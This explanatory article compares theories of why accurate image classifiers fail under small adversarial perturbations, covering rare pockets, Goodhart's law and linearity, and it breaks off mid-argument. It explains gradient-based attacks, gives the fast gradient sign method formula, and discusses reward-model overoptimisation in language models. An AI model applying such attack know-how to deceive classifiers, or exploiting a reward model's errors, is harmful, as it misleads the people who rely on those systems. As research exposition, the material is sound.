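# Competing explanations of why accurate classifiers fail under small input changes

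## What an explanation of adversarial examples must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although its true label has not changed. The standard case is a photograph. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term for images altered by amounts a person can hardly see. In the paper's examples, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled randomly chosen photographs correctly before the change and as "ostrich" after it.

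More than a decade later, researchers still do not agree on the cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) each propose one, and both note the lack of consensus. The proposed causes fall into two broad groups. The first concerns the cues a classifier learns in training, which track the label on ordinary images but stop tracking it when someone optimises against them. The second concerns how many dimensions the data have, how thinly they fill the space of possible images, and how a classifier behaves in the parts of that space they never reach.

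### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

An image classifier is a function $f$ from pixels to class scores. In CIFAR-10, a widely used set of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The input is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier returns ten scores and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface where the prediction changes from one class to another.

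Standard accuracy is the probability of a correct answer on an image $x$ with label $y$ drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\arg\max_c f_c(x) = y\big].$$

In practice, researchers estimate accuracy as the share of correct answers on unmodified test images. Accuracy is an average that weights each image by how often such images occur, so images that never occur do not affect it.

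Researchers make "changed slightly" exact by choosing a norm and a perturbation budget ε. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each colour value separately, while an ℓ2 budget limits the straight-line length of the whole change. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞, so an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale that ordinary image files use. Changing every value by the full 8 levels moves the image √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 in ℓ2, whereas two images of random pixels are about 22.6 apart.

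Norms are a crude measure of how noticeable a change is. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the ℓ∞ norm gives the same size to a change of ε in one corner pixel and a change of ε in every pixel. The definition of an adversarial example is also unsettled. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a broader definition that includes any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it starts from an existing image. The competing explanations address the narrower case, in which the original image is correctly classified and the change is too small to alter what it shows.

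Robust accuracy puts the worst case inside the average:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

Nobody can check every δ, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. A gradient-based attack computes which way to move each pixel to raise the classifier's error, takes a small step that way, moves back within the budget if the step exceeded it, and repeats. A better attack might succeed on images where this one fails, so any reported robust accuracy is an upper estimate.

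A classifier can have high standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues report that a WideResNet-28-10, a common network design, has 94.78% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they report 76.52% and 0% for a ResNet-50.

A classifier can have high standard accuracy and low robust accuracy because robust accuracy depends on far more images. If each colour value can move up to eight levels in either direction, it has 17 options (fewer close to pure black or white). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the budget around it contains about 17^3072, or roughly 10^3780, different images. Standard accuracy depends only on the classifier's answer for the original, while robust accuracy requires the right answer for all of them. A classifier that was wrong on only one in every 10^1000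 of the images around each photograph would have zero robust accuracy, but random sampling would almost certainly miss the errors.

The gap is therefore arithmetically possible, but that doesn't explain why trained networks misclassify inputs so close to nearly every photograph, or where in that enormous set the misclassified inputs lie. Many accounts start from the data manifold, a low-dimensional surface in input space that researchers assume natural images lie on or near. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the surface for a single CIFAR-10 class has about 20 dimensions, out of the input space's 3,072. A change along the surface, such as a cat turning its head, is called on-manifold, while one that leads away from it, such as a faint speckle that no camera would produce, is off-manifold.

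### The facts to be explained

Adversarial examples lie close to almost every input, though the proportion varies with the data. Szegedy and colleagues found one for every sample they tried, on every network. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained small networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median pairing, the network classified 95.80% of test images correctly, and a gradient-based attack could change the answer on 89.96%. For two ready-made ImageNet networks, the shares were 94.2% and 97.07%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, the share was only 53%.

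Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation almost never changes a classifier's answer. For each image they could attack, Sutton and colleagues drew 2,000 random perturbations up to twice as long as the successful attack. On CIFAR-10, only 0.17% of those images had at least one draw that changed the answer. At five times the length the figure was 2.57%, and at ten times 40.57%. This is partly because, in 3,072 dimensions, a random step of length $r$ typically moves only about $r/55$ along any one chosen direction. Random noise therefore makes little progress towards a nearby boundary, while an attacker who knows the direction can move straight towards it. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of random noise crossing a flat boundary shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

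Training with random noise does not protect a classifier either. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a one-step gradient attack. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Networks trained with two kinds of random noise, each the same size as the attack, misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

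An adversarial example made for one network also often fools another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half fooled a network of the same design trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations by about two thirds, the rate rose to 43%, while the rate for noise was only 2.7%. Transfer is therefore partial and depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. Comparisons of transfer attacks allow for this. For example, the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) uses a limit of 16/255 on ImageNet images, double the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Transfer also occurs between networks with very different designs. *Defense That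 Attacks* (2025) covers transfer in both directions between convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and vision transformers, which relate patches of it to one another.

Classifiers that misclassify the same adversarial example tend to give it the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial images of digits that a deep network had misclassified. When both were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the network 84.6% of the time. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would match about 11% of the time.

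Adversarial training reduces the problem and often costs accuracy. The method attacks the network throughout its own training and corrects it on the results, so that the weights θ minimise the worst-case loss instead of the ordinary one:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

On MNIST, adversarial training cut the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' model on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though only against their one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, the top entry of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% standard accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust models are still substantially less accurate on unmodified images than ordinarily trained ones, especially on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, though the gap has shrunk over the years. But in the MNIST experiment,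 adversarial training slightly reduced the error on unmodified digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. An explanation that makes the trade-off inevitable everywhere must account for that result.

An explanation must also account for how the perturbations look. On ordinary deep networks they resemble noise; Tanay and Griffin describe those for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, as fine high-frequency structure with no readable meaning. On adversarially trained networks, some meaning appears. Salvatore and colleagues started from random pixels and adjusted them until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with high confidence. The results still looked like noise for an ordinary network, but a network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. This evidence is indirect because they did not perturb photographs, and most classes were unreadable even with the robust network.

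Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, recorded which wrong classes lie nearest to each test image. After adversarial training, the mix of nearest wrong classes became more even for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which they interpreted as a weaker link between closeness and meaning. The evidence supports little more than a partial link between the two.

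### Rare pockets, the first explanation

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets". In their account, these examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet they are dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so there is one next to every test image.

Tanay and Griffin turn the analogy into a classifier that labels real numbers as positive or negative. It is right on every irrational number and wrong on every rational one. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so standard accuracy is 100%. But every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so robust accuracy is 0% at any perturbation budget above zero. Testing with random noise doesn't reveal the fault, because adding random noise to an irrational number produces a rational one with probability zero.

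The idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets explains why they are so close to ordinary inputs and why noise is harmless, but not why they transfer between networks. If each network has its own pockets, there is no reason for two networks with different designs and no shared training images to have them in the same places, let alone to give the same wrong answer there. Goodfellow and colleagues made this objection within a year. Szegedy and colleagues had already conceded part of the problem. They calculated how much each layer of a network can magnify a small change, and noted that this does not explain why the examples carry over to other networks.

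The hypothesis is little better at explaining the effect of adversarial training. It predicts that filling the pockets around training images should do little about the pockets around new ones, but adversarial training cut the error on attacked test digits by a factor of five. The hypothesis also doesn't address what the perturbations look like.

The comparison with the rational numbers also gets the geometry wrong. A network's scores are continuous functions of the pixels, so if a wrong class leads by any margin at some point, it leads throughout a small ball around that point. The rational numbers contain no such ball. The pockets could still be many small, separate regions, but measurements suggest otherwise. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the direction of their attack, the wrong answer, once reached, persisted over a wide range of step sizes.

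Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. They also tried random mixtures of those directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly throughout, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. This does not show that the misclassified regions take up a large share of all directions, because 50 is a small fraction of the 3,072 input dimensions and the search picked directions in which the boundary was close.

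The old idea is right that adversarial examples are improbable, under both the data distribution and random noise, but wrong that they are scattered.

### Sufficient, necessary and operative causes

A cause is sufficient if a classifier that has it must have adversarial examples. Sufficiency is easy to show in a model built for the purpose, but such a model may not explain trained networks. The classifier on the real numbers perfectly reproduces the puzzle of an accurate classifier that fails under small input changes, yet nobody believes that a trained network works that way. Claims of sufficiency can also be wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues hold that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient. Tanay and Griffin reply with a counterexample that uses two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white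 in the other. A linear classifier separates the classes without error, and the only way to change its answer is to shift the right half through grey towards the other colour, which a person would also see.

A cause is necessary if adversarial examples never occur without it, so a single counterexample shows that a proposed cause is not necessary. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the extreme non-linearity of deep networks causes adversarial examples, but an attack by Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error of a purely linear classifier of threes and sevens from 1.6% to 99%. Tanay and Griffin dispute this counterexample, arguing that the changes to those digits are plainly visible and so belong to a different and weaker phenomenon.

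An explanation of adversarial examples should above all show that its proposed cause is present in the networks people actually train and produces their errors. The natural test is to change the suspected cause in such a network, hold the rest as fixed as possible, and see whether robustness changes as predicted. Few accounts have passed this test. Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. In toy models, they found that changing superposition changed robustness and that changing robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they report only the second intervention, using adversarial training to alter robustness and then measuring superposition.

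That leaves the direction of causation open, because adversarial training changes many things at once. Paiton and colleagues find that adversarial training also flattens the decision boundary and moves it away from the images. The evidence from Salvatore and colleagues, who trace adversarial examples to the number of dimensions each class fills in input space, has the same problem. As they predicted, robust accuracy across 18 networks was higher where that number was lower, but a training method that changes each separately would produce the same correlation.

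## Adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it to control something. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives banks as an example. If regulators require capital reserves of 3% under an exact definition, accountants will rearrange balance sheets to meet that definition, and the figure becomes a worse guide to whether a bank is sound.

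The argument that adversarial examples are another case runs as follows:

1. A classifier's score for "cat" is a proxy. Its users care about whether the image shows a cat.
2. Training ties the score to the label on ordinary images only, so the link between the two is a statistical regularity of those images.
3. An attacker changes an image to raise the score of a wrong class, while leaving the true label as it was.
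4. Such a regularity tends to fail when someone optimises the proxy.
5. A high score on an attacked image is therefore poor evidence of what the image shows.

Gilmer and colleagues call adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law. This is part of their argument that the problem is not unique to machine learning, since an attacker may also be able to fool a classifier that a programmer wrote by hand, and camouflage fools people. A comment on Arbital signed Sören Mind (2017) had already made a similar link. It supposes that a goal depends on high-level features of the world, which a neural network estimates from its input. Anyone who can adjust the input can then maximise the estimate without producing the features, which Mind calls the standard problem of adversarial examples. Mind adds that the input needs many dimensions, so that there are enough possible changes to search through.

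The argument depends mostly on premise 4. One reason to believe it is that optimising a proxy selects for the proxy's errors, even when the proxy is right on average. Arbital's article describes a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because their estimates can be badly wrong. Similarly, an attacker who looks for the change that most increases a classifier's score will tend to find changes for which the score is unreliable.

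### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a proxy and the optimiser's intended goal. They distinguish four variants, with examples mostly from public policy and statistics. They do not apply these variants to adversarial examples, so the comparisons below are interpretations.

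In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. The explanation of adversarial examples closest to this is that any imperfect classifier makes some mistakes and an attacker finds them. The LessWrong user John_Maxwell (2019) gives a numerical example in *The Goodhart Game*. If one model has 99% accuracy, another has 99.9%, and their mistakes are independent, the better model is right in about 10 of every 11 disagreements. Anyone who has the better model can therefore find the other's mistakes by searching for disagreements. A commenter replied that these mistakes may be far from any image an attacker would start from. For example, a cat detector might wrongly accept close-ups of the sun, but no small change turns a photograph of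 a dog into one.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms. In model insufficiency, a simplified learned relationship is accurate enough where the data lie, but optimisation moves to places where what it leaves out matters. For example, a low-degree polynomial may fit the data well because its missing terms are small there, then fail where they are larger. This resembles the explanation that networks extrapolate too linearly. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs between regions. A rule relating wind speed to height may be correct within the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, and wrong above it. This resembles the explanation that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.

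Neither form fits adversarial examples exactly. Manheim and Garrabrant define extremal Goodhart by extreme values of the proxy, and their formula for regime change applies a different relationship once the proxy passes a threshold. An adversarial image only needs to score higher for the wrong class than for the correct one, and many ordinary images of the wrong class may score higher still. The image has unusual pixels but may have an ordinary score, so the comparison works only if "extreme" describes the image rather than the score.

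Causal Goodhart requires someone to change the proxy without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters the marks in a register and no pupil learns anything. Every adversarial perturbation has this structure, because the object in front of the camera determines the label and the attacker edits the pixels afterwards. The explanation closest to this account is the one based on non-robust features, which are patterns that accompany the label in ordinary photographs but that an attacker can change independently of it.

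The evidence also fits the distinction between selecting images by their score and intervening to raise the score. Selecting the unmodified test images with the highest cat scores from an accurate classifier gives almost entirely pictures of cats, but editing the pixels of a dog photograph to raise the same score still leaves a picture of a dog.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals applies the optimisation pressure. All adversarial examples belong to this category by definition, but it identifies only who is optimising and doesn't specify the mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant describe several ways the adversary can work, including exploiting noise, pushing the system into an extreme region or intervening on a cause.

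### A proxy equal to the goal plus an error

The simplest model of a proxy is

$$M = G + \xi.$$

Let $G$ be how strongly an image really shows a cat, with positive values for cats and negative values for everything else. $M$ is the classifier's cat score and $\xi$ is its error. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then among images with score $m$ the average value of $G$ is

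$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\, m.$$

If $G$ has variance 1 and its correlation with $M$ is 0.9, the fraction is 0.9² = 0.81. Images with a score of 3 then have an average $G$ of 2.43 and an average error of 0.57. Choosing images with higher scores therefore gives clearer cats on average, but their average $G$ is lower than their score.

A photograph of a dog with $G = -2$ and $\xi = 0.1$ has a cat score of −1.9, so the classifier correctly rejects it. If an attacker raises the score to 0.5 without changing what the picture shows, $G$ is still −2, so the error $\xi$ must now be 2.5. Any change in the score is the sum of the changes in $G$ and $\xi$. If $G$ stays the same, the entire gain is error, even if the score and the label agree closely on ordinary images.

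Errors in this example have a standard deviation of 0.48, so only about one natural image in eight million would have an upward error of 2.5. A test set of 10,000 images would almost certainly not contain such an image.

### When optimisation helps, stalls or does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how $G$ changes as one selects candidates more and more strictly for high $M$. They find that the change depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

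With normally distributed goals and errors, the average $G$ keeps rising, although the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the remaining candidates slowly falls to zero. If $G$ can only lie between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the average $G$ rises and then levels off, so further selection is useless. This is called weak Goodhart. In strong Goodhart, the errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors uncommon but far from negligible, and the average $G$ rises and then falls back towards the value it had before any selection. This happens because a very high $M$ then almost always comes from a huge error, which can lift a bad candidate as easily as a good one.

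For such heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a limit on how selective to be. When the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation must be 0.99995.

These results mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal, but Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, optimisation remains "benign": the correlation disappears, but the goal still rises without limit. In another of their examples, the largest errors tend to accompany the smallest values of the goal, and strong optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster there when the error has a lighter tail, so tail thickness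 alone does not determine how bad the outcome will be.

This theory explains how a proxy can be useful under mild selection and fail under strong selection. It doesn't directly cover adversarial examples, because it describes how $G$ responds to selection, while an attacker holds $G$ fixed. Even a benign proxy gives no protection against someone who can raise the error without changing $G$. Majka and El-Mhamdi model no malicious player and leave evasion attacks, their term for adversarial examples, to future work.

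Selectivity is still a useful way to measure how hard an attacker is optimising. A gradient-based attack that changes each pixel by only a few brightness levels searches a tiny region of input space, but it is extremely selective within that region. Suppose an attack moves a CIFAR-10 image a total distance $r$ and advances it $r/2$ along the direction that raises the wrong score fastest. In 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one in $10^{190}$ random steps of the same length would get as far in that direction.

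### People who manipulate a model's inputs

Charles Goodhart himself has co-written a paper on a problem closer to adversarial examples. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a linear model to honest data and publishes it, for example to score applicants for credit. Later applicants know the coefficients $\beta_j$ and can shift each of their inputs by an amount $a_j$, at a cost of

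$$\frac{c}{\gamma}|a_j|^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

They maximize the predicted outcome minus the cost by moving each input by $(|\beta_j|/c)^{1/(\gamma-1)}$ in the direction of its coefficient's sign. The real outcome depends on the true inputs, which don't change, so the whole increase in the prediction is error.

With quadratic costs ($\gamma = 2$), the increase is the sum of the squared coefficients divided by $c$. If the coefficients are 3 and −1 and $c$ is 10, applicants shift the two inputs by 0.3 and −0.1, and the prediction rises by 1. As $\gamma$ grows, shifts below 1 come to cost almost nothing and shifts above 1 cost too much to be worthwhile. In the limit, applicants shift each input by 1 in the direction that raises the prediction, and it rises by 3 + 1 = 4, the sum of the absolute coefficients.

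This limiting case has the same form as an ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier, although Hennessy and Goodhart do not make the comparison. Each input feature can move freely up to a fixed limit, and the attacker moves it the full distance in whichever direction raises the score. The damage equals that limit multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights. It therefore depends on the learned weights as well as on the attacker's optimisation, and smaller weights reduce it. Hennessy and Goodhart recommend constraining the coefficients more tightly as a rough remedy.

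They also give an exact remedy. Because every applicant makes the same shifts, the statistician can subtract the known increase from all predictions and keep the original coefficients. This would not work for an image classifier, since one attacker may push dogs towards "cat" while another pushes cats towards "dog", and most images have no attacker at all. Their more general procedure suits image classifiers better. The statistician considers possible coefficients, works out how people would manipulate their inputs in response, applies those manipulations to the training data and picks the coefficients that fit best. Adversarial training works in much the same way, but without a formula for the manipulation.

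### Over-optimised reward models

Researchers have also studied Goodhart's law in reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in GPT-3-generation language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimised answers against these proxies and tracked the large model's scores, which they treated as the truth.

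One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. As $n$ grew, the true score rose and later fell. They fitted it with

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selection has shifted the distribution of answers. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by $d = \alpha/\beta$ the whole improvement has gone. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues note that regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise could never make the true score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the chosen answers drift away from those the proxy had learned from.

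*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term "Goodharting" for cases in which optimising the proxy first improves behaviour and then, past a threshold, makes it worse. Adversarial examples do not meet this definition. An attack on a classifier has no initial phase of improvement, because the attacker's budget keeps the correct label the same from the first step. Adversarial examples do fit the looser idea of a proxy that fails under optimisation.

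The two searches also choose from different candidates. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes every candidate, so all are reasonably natural text. The largest search by Gao and colleagues kept one answer in 60,000, while a gradient-based attack can find perturbations that random sampling would effectively never produce. This difference suggests one reason why reward models improve answers for a while whereas image classifiers fail immediately. The comparison is rough, however, and Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different optimisation methods.

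John_Maxwell doubts that the analogy between adversarial examples and Goodhart's law is more than an intuition pump. He argues that in Goodhart's law the AI selects an input to maximise something, and no adversary is trying to make it fail. He sees little in common between the two except that models do badly in some parts of input space. The objection goes too far for targeted attacks, where the attacker does maximise a score, such as the classifier's score for "ostrich". But it is right about the attacker's other requirement, that the image must stay close to a photograph of something else, which has no counterpart in Goodhart's law.

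### What the law leaves unexplained

The five-step argument would hold equally well if attackers had to make large, visible changes. Tanay and Griffin's classifier, for example, distinguishes images whose right half is black from those whose right half is white. Its score is a proxy, training fits it to ordinary images, and an attacker is free to optimise it. But the attacker can change the answer only by repainting the right half, which changes what the image shows, so raising $M$ also raises $G$. Optimising a proxy is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

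To explain why a small budget is enough for an attack, we need to bound the error an attacker can create near an image $x$, which is the largest value of $\xi(x+\delta)$ over all changes $\delta$ within the budget. The basic model cannot provide this bound because it treats $\xi$ as a random number attached to each image, with no notion of distance between images. Hennessy and Goodhart's formula provides a bound for linear models, but that bound comes from the model's weights.

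The transfer of adversarial examples between networks raises a similar difficulty. The scores of two separately trained networks can be written as $M_1 = G + \xi_1$ and $M_2 = G + \xi_2$, where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the networks' errors. A perturbation that raises $\xi_1$ will also raise $\xi_2$ only if the errors overlap. Szegedy and colleagues' enlarged perturbations fooled a second network far more often than random noise did, so the errors do overlap. Goodhart's law is compatible with that result, but it would be equally compatible with no transfer.

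Gilmer and colleagues note that small perturbations may fool people who have only a limited time to look, so Goodhart's law seems to apply to human judgement too. But it doesn't explain why people are so much less vulnerable than networks. One possible reason is that nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain, which makes the attacker's search far weaker. Another is that image labels record what people see, so for a human viewer the proxy and the goal are nearly the same. In a related point about values, a commenter on Arbital's article guesses that an AI that optimised a friend's preferences by mistake would probably behave more robustly, because friends have learned similar high-level features and merely give them different importance. On that view, people and networks differ mainly in the features they have learned, and the strength of the attacker's search matters less.

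## Linearity in high dimensions

A linear classifier's weights determine how much error an attacker can create with an input change of a given size. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this fact. They argue that changes too small to notice in any one pixel can have a large effect when thousands of pixels change together, and that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

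The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces attacks on linear classifiers to 2004, when researchers got messages past linear spam filters by altering the text. Those early attacks could change every character in an e-mail, whereas the puzzle with images is that small changes are enough to fool a classifier.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score $s(x) = w\cdot x + b$ and chooses the class by the sign of the score. Adding a change $\delta$ to the image adds $w\cdot\delta = \sum_i w_i\delta_i$ to the score. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker does best to move every input the full distance in the direction of its weight's sign, as Hennessy and Goodhart's applicants do in the limiting case:

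$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each equal to $m$ or $-m$, and each colour value can change by at most 8/255. The worst change moves the score by 3,072 × 8/255 × $m$, or about 96$m$. If each colour value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only √3072 × 8/255 × $m$, or about 1.7$m$. Both changes are equally large in every pixel, but the worst change has √3072, or about 55, times the typical effect of the random one.

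This is the same factor of 55 that limits random steps under an ℓ2 budget. It also explains why training on noisy images gives so little protection, since the noise barely changes the score.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to steganography, or hiding a message inside a picture, because a linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger. They add that a good classifier should ignore very small changes, because an image file with 256 levels per colour value cannot record differences smaller than one level.

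The same reasoning works for other norms. Under an ℓ2 budget, the largest change in the score is ε times the length of the weight vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the general calculation "the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are not merely numerical accidents".

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but its loss $L$ has a gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each one. For a small $\delta$,

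$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\delta$, with the gradient in place of the weights. The worst change within an ℓ∞ budget is therefore

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient calculation and one step. For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, it finds the worst change exactly. For a deep network, it is only as good as the linear approximation.

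Goodfellow and colleagues expected the approximation to be good because engineers keep networks nearly linear to make them easy to train. A ReLU, the most common unit, passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Maxout units take the largest of several linear functions. Even networks of S-shaped sigmoid units mostly operate in the middle of the curve, where it is close to a straight line.

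They tested the attack on several models:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The MNIST budget is a quarter of the pixel range, about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because each MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits. Their own CIFAR-10 budget is not comparable with 8/255 because they rescaled the images first.

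They took the success of such a crude attack as evidence for their hypothesis. They also plotted the ten class scores of a maxout network as they moved an image of one digit along the attack direction. The scores followed long, nearly straight segments.

### Radial basis functions and transfer

The last row of the table shows a much less linear model, a radial basis function (RBF) network. Its score for a class is high only near a learned centre and falls in every direction away from it, whereas a linear score keeps rising the further an image moves in the direction of the weights. When the RBF network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unmodified digits.

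Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar contrast on 10,000 images of pure noise. The maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of them, the linear softmax classifier for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none.

This supports the claim that linear models are overconfident far from the data. It is weaker evidence about adversarial examples, because the RBF network still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits. The network is also shallow and generalises poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper models with quadratic units, every model non-linear enough to resist attack fitted even its training data badly, so they had no accurate, strongly non-linear network to compare with the ordinary ones.

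They explain in two steps why attacks transfer between networks. First, an attack works whenever its direction has a positive dot product with the gradient and the step is large enough, so many directions work. Second, they suppose that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task. That classifier learns similar weights from different training samples, so the networks share directions of attack and make the same mistakes.

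Goodfellow and colleagues tested the second step by comparing the mistakes of a linear classifier and an RBF network with those of a deep network. The linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong, while the RBF network did so in only 54.3%. The difference is in the predicted direction, but 54.3% is still far above chance. They suggest that the RBF network itself has a strong linear component. Another possibility is that some digits look alike, so almost any classifier would confuse the same pairs.

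An experiment that averaged the predictions of twelve maxout networks fits the linear account better. An attack designed against the whole group produced a 91.1% error rate, and an attack designed against only one member still produced 87.9%. Averaging should cancel weaknesses specific to individual networks, but it would not remove a direction that all twelve shared.

### Whether the score grows too

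Tanay and Griffin object that although the effect of the attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so does the ordinary score $w\cdot x$, if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio between the two stays constant, so a higher dimension should not make attacks any easier.

They tested this with two linear classifiers that distinguish threes from sevens, one using the original 28 × 28 images and the other using versions enlarged to 200 × 200, with a little noise added to both sets. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. Fooling them on 99% of digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, even though the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

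The objection is correct for those images, but whether it holds in general depends on how the ordinary score adds up. An attacker can change a linear classifier's answer only if

$$|s(x)| < \varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

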